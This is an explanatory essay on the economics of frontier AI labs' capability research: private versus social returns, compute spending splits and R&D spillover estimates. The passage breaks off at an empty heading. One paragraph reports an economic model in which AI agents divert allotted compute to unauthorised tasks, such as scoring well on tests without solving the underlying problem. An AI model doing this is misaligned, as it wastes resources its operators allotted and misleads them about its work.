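# Do AI labs invest too much or too little in capability research?

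## What would count as too much or too little capability research?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. Capability research is the work of making a lab's next model more capable than its last, and each lab has to decide how much money, talent and hardware to put into it. The most profitable amount for the lab may not be the amount that does the most good overall, and it is not obvious which is larger.

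The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lab builds a model. Developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. They then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Finally, they build the model into a product and release it. From then on, the lab also has to pay for inference, which means running the trained model to serve users. When someone asks for a travel plan, for example, chips in a data centre generate it.

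AI labs use the same compute (chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them) for research and for inference, which serves customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute between inference, capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Gan's reference case assumes that 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to inference. Real labs can differ widely from this split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

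The percentages also make the uses look more separate than they are. Some safety work also makes models more capable, as Gan points out. And most capability research happens outside the big training runs that people tend to picture. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs behind released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other exploratory work.

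A lab can supply a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the lab controls or rents, and customers reach it through a chatbot or a programming interface that connects it to their own software. They pay by the token (a small unit of text, code or image) or by monthly subscription, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. In economic terms, customers rent the model, and the lab can change or withdraw it. With open weights, the lab publishes the model's weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, modify and run, and the lab cannot take them back.

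Whether a lab charges for a model affects both who benefits from it and who pays for the next one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that one person's use of a trained model's weights leaves no less for anyone else, so users benefit most from an existing model when it is free. But a free model brings in no money to develop its successor, so the lab needs another source of income. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models partly because its main income came from advertising.

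### Private and social return

The private return on a research project is what the lab gains from it. The social return is what everyone gains, including the lab, minus losses and harms to others. Both returns can be compared with the project's cost.

Suppose Project A would cost a lab 60 units of money and produce a better model that earns the lab 50. The model would also be worth 40 more to users than they pay for it. But 20 of the lab's earnings would be profit that a rival would otherwise have made from customers who switch. That 20 is a transfer between labs, so it must be subtracted from the total. The social return is 50 + 40 − 20 = 70, which exceeds the cost of 60, so the project should go ahead. The lab would reject it, however, because it would earn only 50.

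Project B also costs 60, but in a market where the lab can take much more from its rival. It earns the lab 70, of which 45 is profit taken from the rival, and users gain only 10. The social return is 70 + 10 − 45 = 35. The lab goes ahead because it makes a profit of 10, although the lab, its rival and users together end up 25 worse off.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 60 |
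| Lab's earnings (private return) | 50 | 70 |
| Profit taken from the rival | 20 | 45 |
| Users' unpaid gain | 40 | 10 |
| Both labs' combined return | 30 | 25 |
| Social return | 70 | 35 |
| Lab's decision | Refuses | Goes ahead |
| Better decision for everyone | Go ahead | Refuse |

The industry could invest too much in one kind of capability research and too little in another in the same year. A lab might pass over research that would mostly benefit other people while spending heavily on research meant to win customers from a competitor. Total spending could then look about right even though the money was poorly divided.

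The example simplifies by treating 60 as the cost to everyone. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that AI investment has an opportunity cost, so it should be compared with realistic alternatives and judged by its full social return. For a lab that is short of chips, the nearest alternative to research is inference. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reports that customers want more compute than it has. Moving an hour of compute into research may then deprive a customer of a service worth more than its price. The lab counts the revenue it gives up but has no reason to count the value the customer loses beyond that price. Project A would no longer be worth doing if these uncounted losses, or the expected harm to bystanders, came to more than 10.

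The private return is not always pure profit, either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with a stated public purpose. Such a company could in principle fund Project A at a loss, or turn down Project B. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens, because Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

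### Three benchmarks

Whether labs do too much capability research depends on the level used for comparison, and people who say "too much" often have different levels in mind.

The social optimum is the amount of research at which one more unit would bring a social return equal to its cost, including effects on users, rival labs and bystanders. It is the benchmark that matters for public policy, but it is also the hardest to locate because much of what it includes has no market price. It concerns the last unit of research, not the whole programme. A lab could be right to run ninety of its hundred projects and wrong to run the other ten, and showing that AI as a whole is valuable would not show that those ten were worth running.

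A second benchmark is the joint-profit optimum, the amount of research that would maximise the labs' combined profit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of it. In its model, each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, and labs that arrive sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same share for every lab to maximise their total payoff. Some lab wins the prize whatever the common share is, so under the rule the prize gives no reason to hurry. The labs go much faster in the race than under the rule.

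Gan states explicitly that the common rule differs from a social optimum, since it leaves out the benefits to consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. That result therefore doesn't prove that there is too much research from society's point of view. Leaving out consumers' benefits makes the joint-profit optimum too low, while leaving out harm beyond the labs makes it too high. In the example above, a single owner of both labs would see a combined return of 30 on Project A and 25 on Project B, and would refuse both. From society's point of view, the owner would be right to refuse B but should accept A.

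In Gan's setting, the labs all head for the same endpoint, and research determines when they get there. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival modestly, from 18 months to about 22, because the stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime. Too much research in a model like this means arriving too soon, whereas in Project B it means using resources on something that was not worth them at all. Evidence of too much research in one sense need not be evidence of it in the other.

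The remaining benchmark is what investors would want with hindsight. Most talk of an AI bubble is about this benchmark. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's planned share sale followed weeks of concern over stretched valuations and heavy spending. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this concern. In its model, a firm whose AI is only slightly better than its rivals' captures a disproportionate share of the market. Under a wide range of assumptions, firms in the model invest as much as they can, and for most of them the investment does not pay off.

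If that happens, it would show that investors had lost money, but not necessarily that society had. If a lab misjudged the market and funded Project A, its investors would lose 10, while everyone together would be 10 better off. Investors in Project B would be pleased with a result that left everyone together worse off. So a crash would not prove that labs had done too much research, nor would a boom prove that they had done too little. Hindsight is also a harsh standard for research, because a sensible bet can fail. A bubble would still be some evidence of too much research, because a model that nobody will pay for may well do users little good, but it has to be weighed alongside the gains that investors never receive.

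Korinek and Vipra mention a 2024 report in whose title Goldman Sachs asked whether generative AI meant too much spending for too little benefit. That question can't be answered without specifying whose benefit is meant.

### Why the answer could go either way

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that theory alone can settle whether investment is too high or too low. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies investment in AI capacity by firms in general, which is broader than capability research at frontier labs, but the comparison of private with social return is the same. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without solving the problem behind it. More diversion across the economy raises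 the chance of a loss that affects everyone.

In an economy with one sector, the market can invest too much because each investor takes wages and the common risk as given. When all investors expand together, wages rise, useful work by the agents becomes less profitable, and the agents divert more. This diversion directly raises the common risk, which makes useful work even less rewarding. Under the conditions Pinter sets out, a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off.

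With two sectors the result can reverse. In Pinter's numerical example, one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and final goods need both. More AI capacity in the device sector means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and diversion among them falls by more than it rises among device makers. The market had therefore been investing too little in the device sector. This result disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other. Still, it shows that we can't tell whether the market invests too much or too little just from knowing that private and social returns differ. The answer depends on the particular forces involved, which need to be examined and, where possible, measured.

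Five forces seem to matter most for capability research at frontier labs. Uncaptured value pushes research below the social optimum, because users and other firms gain from better models without paying the lab for the full benefit. Rivalry pushes research above the optimum when part of the reward is profit taken from competitors, or when a lab hurries to be first. Lasting products can push in either direction, since an old model that still works competes with its replacement, and the effect depends largely on whether the lab rents the model out or hands it over permanently. Copying reduces what a lab can earn from a breakthrough, although Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that a short lead also puts companies under pressure to keep improving their models. Shared danger pushes research above the optimum, because a lab that speeds up keeps the commercial benefit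 while other people bear much of any added risk of catastrophe.

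## How much do labs spend on capability research, and how do they decide?

The most detailed public accounts of a frontier lab come from Anthropic's share-sale filing of October 2026 and an amendment a week later. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Costs also grew, and the operating loss (operating costs minus revenue) reached $8.06 billion in 2025.

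Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its operating loss shrank to $1.3 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, more than half of all operating expenses. The net loss was much larger, at $104 billion, but it has little to do with research. About $94 billion of it is an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares, which rose in value along with the company.

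### What the labs spend on research

Anthropic discloses its total compute bill and the cost of serving paying customers, but not what it spends on research, so Tom's Hardware estimated it by subtraction. Of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about 52 percent. Spending on capability research must be somewhat less than the remainder, which also covers safety research and staff using Claude for ordinary office work.

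OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and training made up nearly three-quarters of the total. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The documents spread part of the research cost over several years without giving the number of years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

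Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference. Research's share had fallen, but Epoch AI projected that spending on research compute would nearly double from the year before, to about $9 billion. Whether a lab does too much research depends on the amount, so the share alone can be a poor guide. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion and reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said revenue would reach an annual pace of $20 billion by the end of 2025.

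Much less is known about Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are part of larger companies. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity each had at the end of 2025, but not how they divided it. Even Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, because outsiders can't see how Google splits its chips among the lab, cloud customers and other products.

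| Lab and period | Compute spending | Share for research and training | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $6.8bn | About 74% | Estimates by Epoch AI from investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17bn | Roughly half | Estimates by Epoch AI from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | At least 52%, with internal use | Spending disclosed, share estimated by Tom's Hardware |
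| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | At least 66%, with internal use | Spending disclosed, share estimated by Tom's Hardware |

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a rule of thumb in the same range in a 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said a typical lab uses 50 percent of its compute for research, 10 percent for developing the actual model and 40 percent for inference. He also said that Anthropic, which had gigawatts of computing capacity, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train its Mythos model, and that most of the rest of its research compute went to trying out ideas.

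### Why a lab does not put everything into research

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained how he thinks about the split. He used round numbers to describe the industry and said they were not Anthropic's own.

In Amodei's account, a lab first decides how much compute to buy, because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. It then divides that compute between training and inference. A lab that put everything into training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or secure compute for the following year. If it used all its compute to serve customers, its models would fall behind and the customers would leave. The best share for training must be somewhere in between, and Amodei uses half as his example.

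Amodei argues that diminishing returns keep a lab from spending a much larger share of its compute on training. A model's performance rises roughly with the logarithm of its training compute, so each doubling improves it by about the same amount. Suppose a lab with $100 billion of compute raises the training portion from $50 billion to $70 billion. That is 1.4 times as much training compute, or about half a doubling. A lab spending only $5 billion on training could get the same improvement for an extra $2 billion. At the larger scale, Amodei says, the lab might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

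Dwarkesh Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50 percent as fixed. If progress is so valuable, why not go higher and give up the profit? Diminishing returns don't settle this by themselves, as a little algebra shows. In Amodei's example, $50 billion of inference brings in $150 billion, or $3 for every dollar. Suppose customers would buy any extra inference at the same price, and write the long-run value to the lab of *R* billion dollars of training compute as *V* ln *R*. The lab then chooses *R* to maximise

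3(100 − *R*) + *V* ln *R*.

The lab stops adding training when the last dollar spent on it is worth $3, the amount that dollar would earn from customers. This happens at *R* = *V*/3. Half is the right share if *V* is 150, meaning that each doubling of training compute is worth about $104 billion to the lab in later earnings. If a doubling is worth $146 billion, the right share is 70 percent. Extra research eventually stops paying because its returns are logarithmic, but the stopping point depends on how much the lab expects to earn from a better model. *V* also counts only the lab's own return, so the best share for the lab may not be the best for everyone.

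### Why profit depends on predicting demand

A lab in Amodei's example that predicts demand correctly pays $100 billion for compute, earns $150 billion and makes a profit of $50 billion. But it ordered the compute long before it knew how much customers would want. If they want less, the unused chips go to research and the lab may lose money. If they want more, inference crowds out research and profit rises. Keeping his ratio of $3 in revenue for each dollar of inference gives these results:

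| Inference that customers want | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $90bn | $70bn | −$10bn |
| $50bn | $150bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $60bn | $180bn | $40bn | $80bn |

On this view a large research share may simply mean that a lab overestimated its sales.

Amodei gives growth as a separate reason for losses. A model might cost $1 billion to train in one year, then earn $4 billion and cost $1 billion to run the next, for a profit of $2 billion. If the lab spends $10 billion training its successor in the meantime, the company still loses money. Amodei expects labs to become profitable once training budgets stop growing so fast. He also expects profits to survive competition, because the high cost of entry keeps the number of labs small.

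Anthropic's 2026 results fit part of this account. The company had told investors to expect profits from 2028, but revenue grew much faster than planned, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

The third quarter fits this pattern less well. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose again, to $17.0 billion, but that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company, which blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Compute bought at short notice costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and it made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. So a lab that ordered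 too little compute can rent more at a high price and keep its research going, instead of taking chips away from research and collecting a profit.

Amodei also said that demand, not the lab, determines the split. That is hard to reconcile with the first half of 2026, when, by Anthropic's account, customers wanted more compute than it had. In his example, this should have left less compute for research, yet at least 66 percent of compute went to research, training and internal use. Some of that may have been hard to move to customers at short notice, but Anthropic probably chose to reserve a good deal of compute for research.

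### How a lab could go bankrupt by buying too much

Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying as much compute as it could get. This seemed to contradict Amodei's expectation that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within a year or two, and would bring in trillions of dollars.

Amodei answered that he was much less sure about the revenue than about the technology. Companies have to approve new software, check its security and change how they work. A model might discover a new drug quickly, but the drug would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured. He thought the large revenues could arrive one to five years after the technology, though he doubted they would take the full five.

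Ordering compute ahead of revenue leaves little room for error. Anthropic entered 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold each year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring that to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, on contracts of perhaps five years. But if revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach only $250 billion by then. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save a company that had ordered so much.

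Amodei therefore aimed to buy enough for strong growth but not for the full tenfold increase, and he relied on Anthropic's high margins to absorb mistakes. Dwarkesh Patel said a rival might buy the trillion dollars' worth. Amodei agreed that the rival would gain something, but thought it might go bankrupt first. He had the impression that some other companies had not worked through the risks they were taking.

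Anthropic's commitments have grown a great deal since then, to about $895 billion in signed contracts by November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reported that about half would fall due before the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September, which is about a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace ($68 billion). The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so one bad year would probably not bankrupt it. It can leave some contracts early. After early 2027, it can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. But it must pay for much of the capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use it. A slump lasting several years would be far more dangerous, and the lab would have cheap chips for research throughout.

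### The argument for spending more

Dylan Patel thinks that labs will put a growing share of their compute into training. He says a megawatt of computing capacity costs a lab $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from one. The lab can spend the difference on training its next model. He says that a year or so earlier, labs were mostly paying for training with investors' money.

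Anthropic's accounts support the claim that customers can now pay for the research. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026, the company had 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. This left about $10.8 billion, well above what it could have spent on research compute in those months, though salaries and other costs used up the rest.

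High revenue from inference doesn't necessarily mean a lab should spend more on training. It makes research easier to fund, but it also means the lab gives up more revenue when it uses a chip for research instead of for a customer. In the earlier calculation, if each dollar of inference brought in $5 instead of $3 and *V* stayed at 150, the best amount to spend on training would fall from $50 billion to $30 billion. Dwarkesh Patel raised the same difficulty in his interview with Dylan Patel. If a gigawatt could earn $100 billion, a lab with 20 gigawatts that moved another tenth of its compute into training might give up $200 billion of revenue, and its shareholders might object.

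Dylan Patel replied that the labs' executives and boards would still choose to build more capable AI, because they expect it to be far more profitable later. He added that the labs were not calculating those future earnings. The cost of moving chips would be lower than $200 billion if customers would not buy that much extra inference at the current price.

His evidence that the shift has begun is suggestive at best. He observed that Anthropic was adding more compute each month while its revenue gains were no longer increasing, and inferred that more of the new compute was going to research. But revenue growth can slow for other reasons. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to a period when the company's models had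 become less attractive relative to its rivals' models.

A better reason to expect a rising share is that better models may speed up the search for still better ones. Each step in capability would then be worth more to the lab, and *V* would rise. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do more and more of its AI research, and the company tells investors that it would lose to rivals if the plan failed. Rijo reports that Anthropic now believes its models may soon meet the company's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

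The heads of Google and Meta have argued that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could use spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow.

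Google and Meta can agree with Amodei about the technology and still reach a different decision, because they have large advertising profits to absorb a mistake, whereas Anthropic depends on selling AI and on its investors. A company that builds data centres with its own money can also rent out what it doesn't need. Dylan Patel says that SpaceX has rented capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, well above the usual price. Renting out spare capacity makes overbuilding much safer for one company as long as others are short of compute, but it would help little if demand for AI fell short everywhere at once.

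### What the accounts leave out

Pichai, Zuckerberg and Amodei were all talking about risks to their own companies, and more about total compute than about the share that goes to research. A company can be right about those risks and still do too much or too little research from society's point of view.

A lab with a research share of 66 percent could be funding projects like Project A or Project B in the earlier example. Suppose a new model brings the lab an extra $10 billion of revenue. The model resembles Project A if the customers are new to AI and save $30 billion by using it, and Project B if they left a rival whose model was almost as good. The lab's accounts look the same in both cases.

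The accounts can also record a benefit to customers as a setback. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic $600 million, which its customers kept, but the company's results show this only as slower growth.

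## How much of a better model's value does its maker keep?

A lab can miss out on the value of a better model in two ways. Users may pay less than the model is worth to them, and other researchers may build on the work without paying, a benefit that economists call a knowledge spillover.

Either leak can lead a lab to turn down research like Project A. But a lab that keeps only a small share of the value may still make a profit. Suppose a project costs $10 million and creates $1 billion of value, of which the lab keeps 2 percent. The lab receives $20 million, so it goes ahead. If a second project costs the same but creates only $400 million, the lab would receive $8 million and turn it down, even though the project is worth forty times its cost. Value is lost on projects like the second one, which a lab would take on if it could keep a little more. Evidence about the average return on past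 research is only a rough guide to such projects.

### What innovators keep across the economy

The best-known estimate comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he derived equations linking the profits firms earn from their own innovations to technological progress, and estimated them for American nonfarm business as a whole and for major industries. If innovators kept most of the gains, profits should be much higher when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus concluded that firms capture only a minuscule fraction of the value, about 2 percent by an estimate he first published in 2004. The rest goes to firms that copy the new methods and to customers, who pay lower prices.

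That figure combines both leaks. Knowledge spillovers are hard to measure separately because a rival's discovery can give a company useful ideas while also taking away its customers. Researchers who look only at the net effect can't tell a small spillover from a large one offset by lost sales.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology do not always sell similar products. They measured how close each pair of firms was in technology by comparing the kinds of patents the firms held, and how close the pair was in the market by comparing the industries in which the firms made their sales. For each firm, they then added up all other firms' research twice, first giving more weight to firms with similar technology and then to firms with similar products.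 Finally, they estimated how each total affected the firm's productivity, patents, research spending and stock market value.

An earlier study found that spillovers from research and development (R&D) were much larger than the losses to rivals, and that R&D returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the work in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms. In the original study, an extra dollar of R&D raised output by 55.0 cents a year across the economy and 20.7 cents at the firm itself. The new figures were 57.7 and 13.6 cents.

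Lucking and colleagues estimate that a firm that adds 1 percent to its stock of research raises its own output by only 0.015 percent through better productivity. If all firms with similar technology add 1 percent to theirs, its output rises by 0.231 percent. The median firm had $2.345 of output for each dollar of research stock, so the social return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231), or 57.7 percent. The private return leaves out this spillover from other firms and adds 0.043 for sales taken from rivals, which gives 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043), or 13.6 percent. About three-quarters of what the firm earns from extra research therefore comes from sales that its rivals lose.

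These calculations assume that all firms have the same size and the same links to others, that half of a rival's loss in market value reflects lost output and half reflects lower prices, and that the research caused the gains. The last assumption could be wrong, because a promising new field could attract research and raise productivity at many firms at once, even if none learned from the others. To guard against this, the economists used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for reasons that have little to do with a field's prospects. In the newer data, this cut the estimated effect of spillovers on market value by about two-thirds but did not reduce the estimated effect on productivity, which is used to calculate the social return.

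Both studies measure output by firms' sales, so they miss most of what users would have paid above the price. Their estimates of social returns mainly reflect knowledge passing between firms.

### What research returns to society as a whole

In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) asked how much more research an economy should do. They started from earlier studies that compared industries' research spending with later productivity growth. If an industry spends an extra 1 percent of its output on research and its productivity grows 0.3 percentage points faster, the return on its research is about 30 percent. The average return in these studies was about 28 percent when they counted only an industry's own research, and nearly 100 percent when they included its suppliers' research.

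Such comparisons underestimate the return to research, if anything, though critics could object that they ignore some causes of excessive research. Several teams may duplicate the same work, or today's discoveries may use up the easy ideas and leave harder ones for later. Jones and Williams worked out what the comparisons would find in an economy where these things happen. They found that the true return would equal the estimated return plus (1 − *λ*)*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of output and *λ* measures how well extra research avoids duplication. *λ* is 1 without duplication and smaller with it, so duplication makes the extra term positive.

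Society should then expand research until its return falls to that of other investments, which Jones and Williams put at 7 percent, the long-run average for shares. In their model, the estimated return is inversely proportional to the share of output spent on research, so lowering it from 30 percent to 7 percent takes about 4.3 times as much research (30 ÷ 7). When they published the work in 1998, they gave a more cautious figure of at least two to four times.

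Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided tracing spillovers from firm to firm. They imagined that the United States stopped all R&D for one year and then resumed exactly where it had left off. The country would save a year's research spending, but it would reach every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit of each dollar of research is

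(*g* / *r*) ÷ (*x* / *y*),

where *g* is yearly growth in income per person, *r* is the discount rate and *x*/*y* is the share of national income that goes to research. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and a research share of 2.7 percent, a dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits. Failed projects and duplicated work are already in the total, because the calculation compares all research spending with all growth.

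The weak point is the assumption that growth would stop without R&D. If half of it came from people learning on the job, for example, the return would be half as large. Jones and Summers tried a number of other changes:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive 10 years later | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive 20 years later | $4.90 |
| Net private investment counts as a cost of innovation | $5.30 |
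| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |

They settled on about $5 as a conservative estimate.

This is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's estimate that firms keep about 2 percent of the value. If a dollar of research creates $5 of value, a firm keeping 2 percent gets back 10 cents. Even if it creates $13.30, the firm gets back only 27 cents, and no company would keep paying for research on those terms. The most likely explanation is that Nordhaus compares profits with the gains from all technological progress, much of which owes little to any company's research budget, while Jones and Summers credit R&D with all the growth. The firm data suggest that companies that do a lot of research keep a larger share. Lucking and colleagues estimate that the private return is a little under a quarter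 of the social return, although most of that private return comes at rivals' expense. So 2 percent is probably too low for a frontier lab.

### Who gets the value of AI models

A model's price is a poor measure of what users gain from it. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25 per million tokens of output, with MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15. Someone who would have paid $10 for the Chinese model gains $8.85 on every million tokens. A customer who chooses Opus anyway must think its advantage is worth at least $23.85, if both models need about the same number of tokens for the job. The advantage could be worth $30 or $300 to that customer at the same price.

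Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that cheap models limit what the leading labs can charge, so most of the new value will go to users. A lab can charge only for what its model does better than the next-best choice.

Even so, the lab may have enough reason to improve the model. Suppose an improvement is worth $100 a month to a customer, and rivals offer the same thing after six months. The lab can charge up to $100 a month extra while it is ahead, so it collects up to $600. After that, competition ends the extra charge and the customer keeps the benefit. If all later models keep the improvement, it is worth $1,200 a year indefinitely, or $24,000 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, and the lab has kept at most 2.5 percent of that.

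The calculation assumes that the rivals learned the improvement from the lab. If they would have found it just as soon on their own, the lab's work gave the customer only six months of earlier access. That was worth $600, and the lab collected all of it. An outsider would see the same prices and the same six-month lead in both cases. Whether labs do too little research depends a good deal on how often rivals learn improvements from each other rather than finding them independently.

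Labs may also find it hard to charge for even a temporary advantage. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to push the price of inference towards the cost of producing one more token. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. When two or more firms sell the same thing and customers can switch freely, the firms undercut one another until none makes a profit on the next sale. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to meeting these conditions. At least three labs have similar models, their costs are similar, and software that sends requests to different providers makes switching easy. If prices fell that far, selling access to a better model would not help cover the cost of the research behind it.

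Narayanan and Kapur add that builders of infrastructure have often lost out in this way. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared, while companies that used the networks later made large profits. For AI, Narayanan and Kapur consider investors who spend $4 trillion to $8 trillion on infrastructure and want it back within five years. At a profit margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

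Prices are now far from that low, as Anthropic's high margins show. Narayanan and Kapur attribute these margins to a temporary shortage of computing capacity, and they note that Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, expects the shortage to keep margins high. If SemiAnalysis is right, labs can keep much more of the value while chips are scarce, though some will go to chip makers.

### Keeping the customer instead of the knowledge

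A company can also profit from a discovery that everyone knows about, if rivals need something else to use it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, take this idea from the management scholar David Teece, who asked in 1986 why inventors so often earn less than the firms that follow them. He answered that an inventor's profit depends on whether the inventor can keep control of the knowledge, through patents or secrecy, and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning the equipment, skills and customer relationships that turn the knowledge into a product.

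Azoulay and colleagues doubt that patents and secrecy will keep competitors out of generative AI for long. But they expect the leading companies to control six complementary assets: computing capacity, systems for serving models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, large amounts of private training data, and feedback from users that improves the model. They compare this with Google's search engine and Amazon's online shop, whose rivals understood the technology but could not win over customers with that alone. They therefore predict that a few firms will dominate the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products.

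Garicano and Saa-Requejo dispute the feedback argument. Google could learn from every search, but business customers usually forbid labs to train on their data and keep it on their own computers. The two concede that coding may be an exception. They also report that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with the frontier despite enormous resources, which suggests that the leaders have something money can't quickly buy. Both arguments can hold, because a few labs may stay ahead of everyone else and still compete fiercely with one another on price.

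Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to escape this competition by selling products and services that customers find hard to leave. ChatGPT and Claude Code are early examples, and an extreme one would be an AI agent that had information about the habits and documents of every team in a company. This strategy has let makers of business software keep gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades.

Labs can keep more of the value their models create if customers can't easily leave, but that might not do much for research. Those customers will go on paying whether or not the next model is much better, so a lab earns more from them without having more reason to improve the model, except to win them in the first place. High prices also drive some users away, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that firms building on the models will innovate less if a few labs control access to them. A lab's incentive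 to do research depends on how much more it earns when its model improves, and it could keep half of all the value AI creates without earning much from the next improvement.

### Do the general estimates apply to frontier labs?

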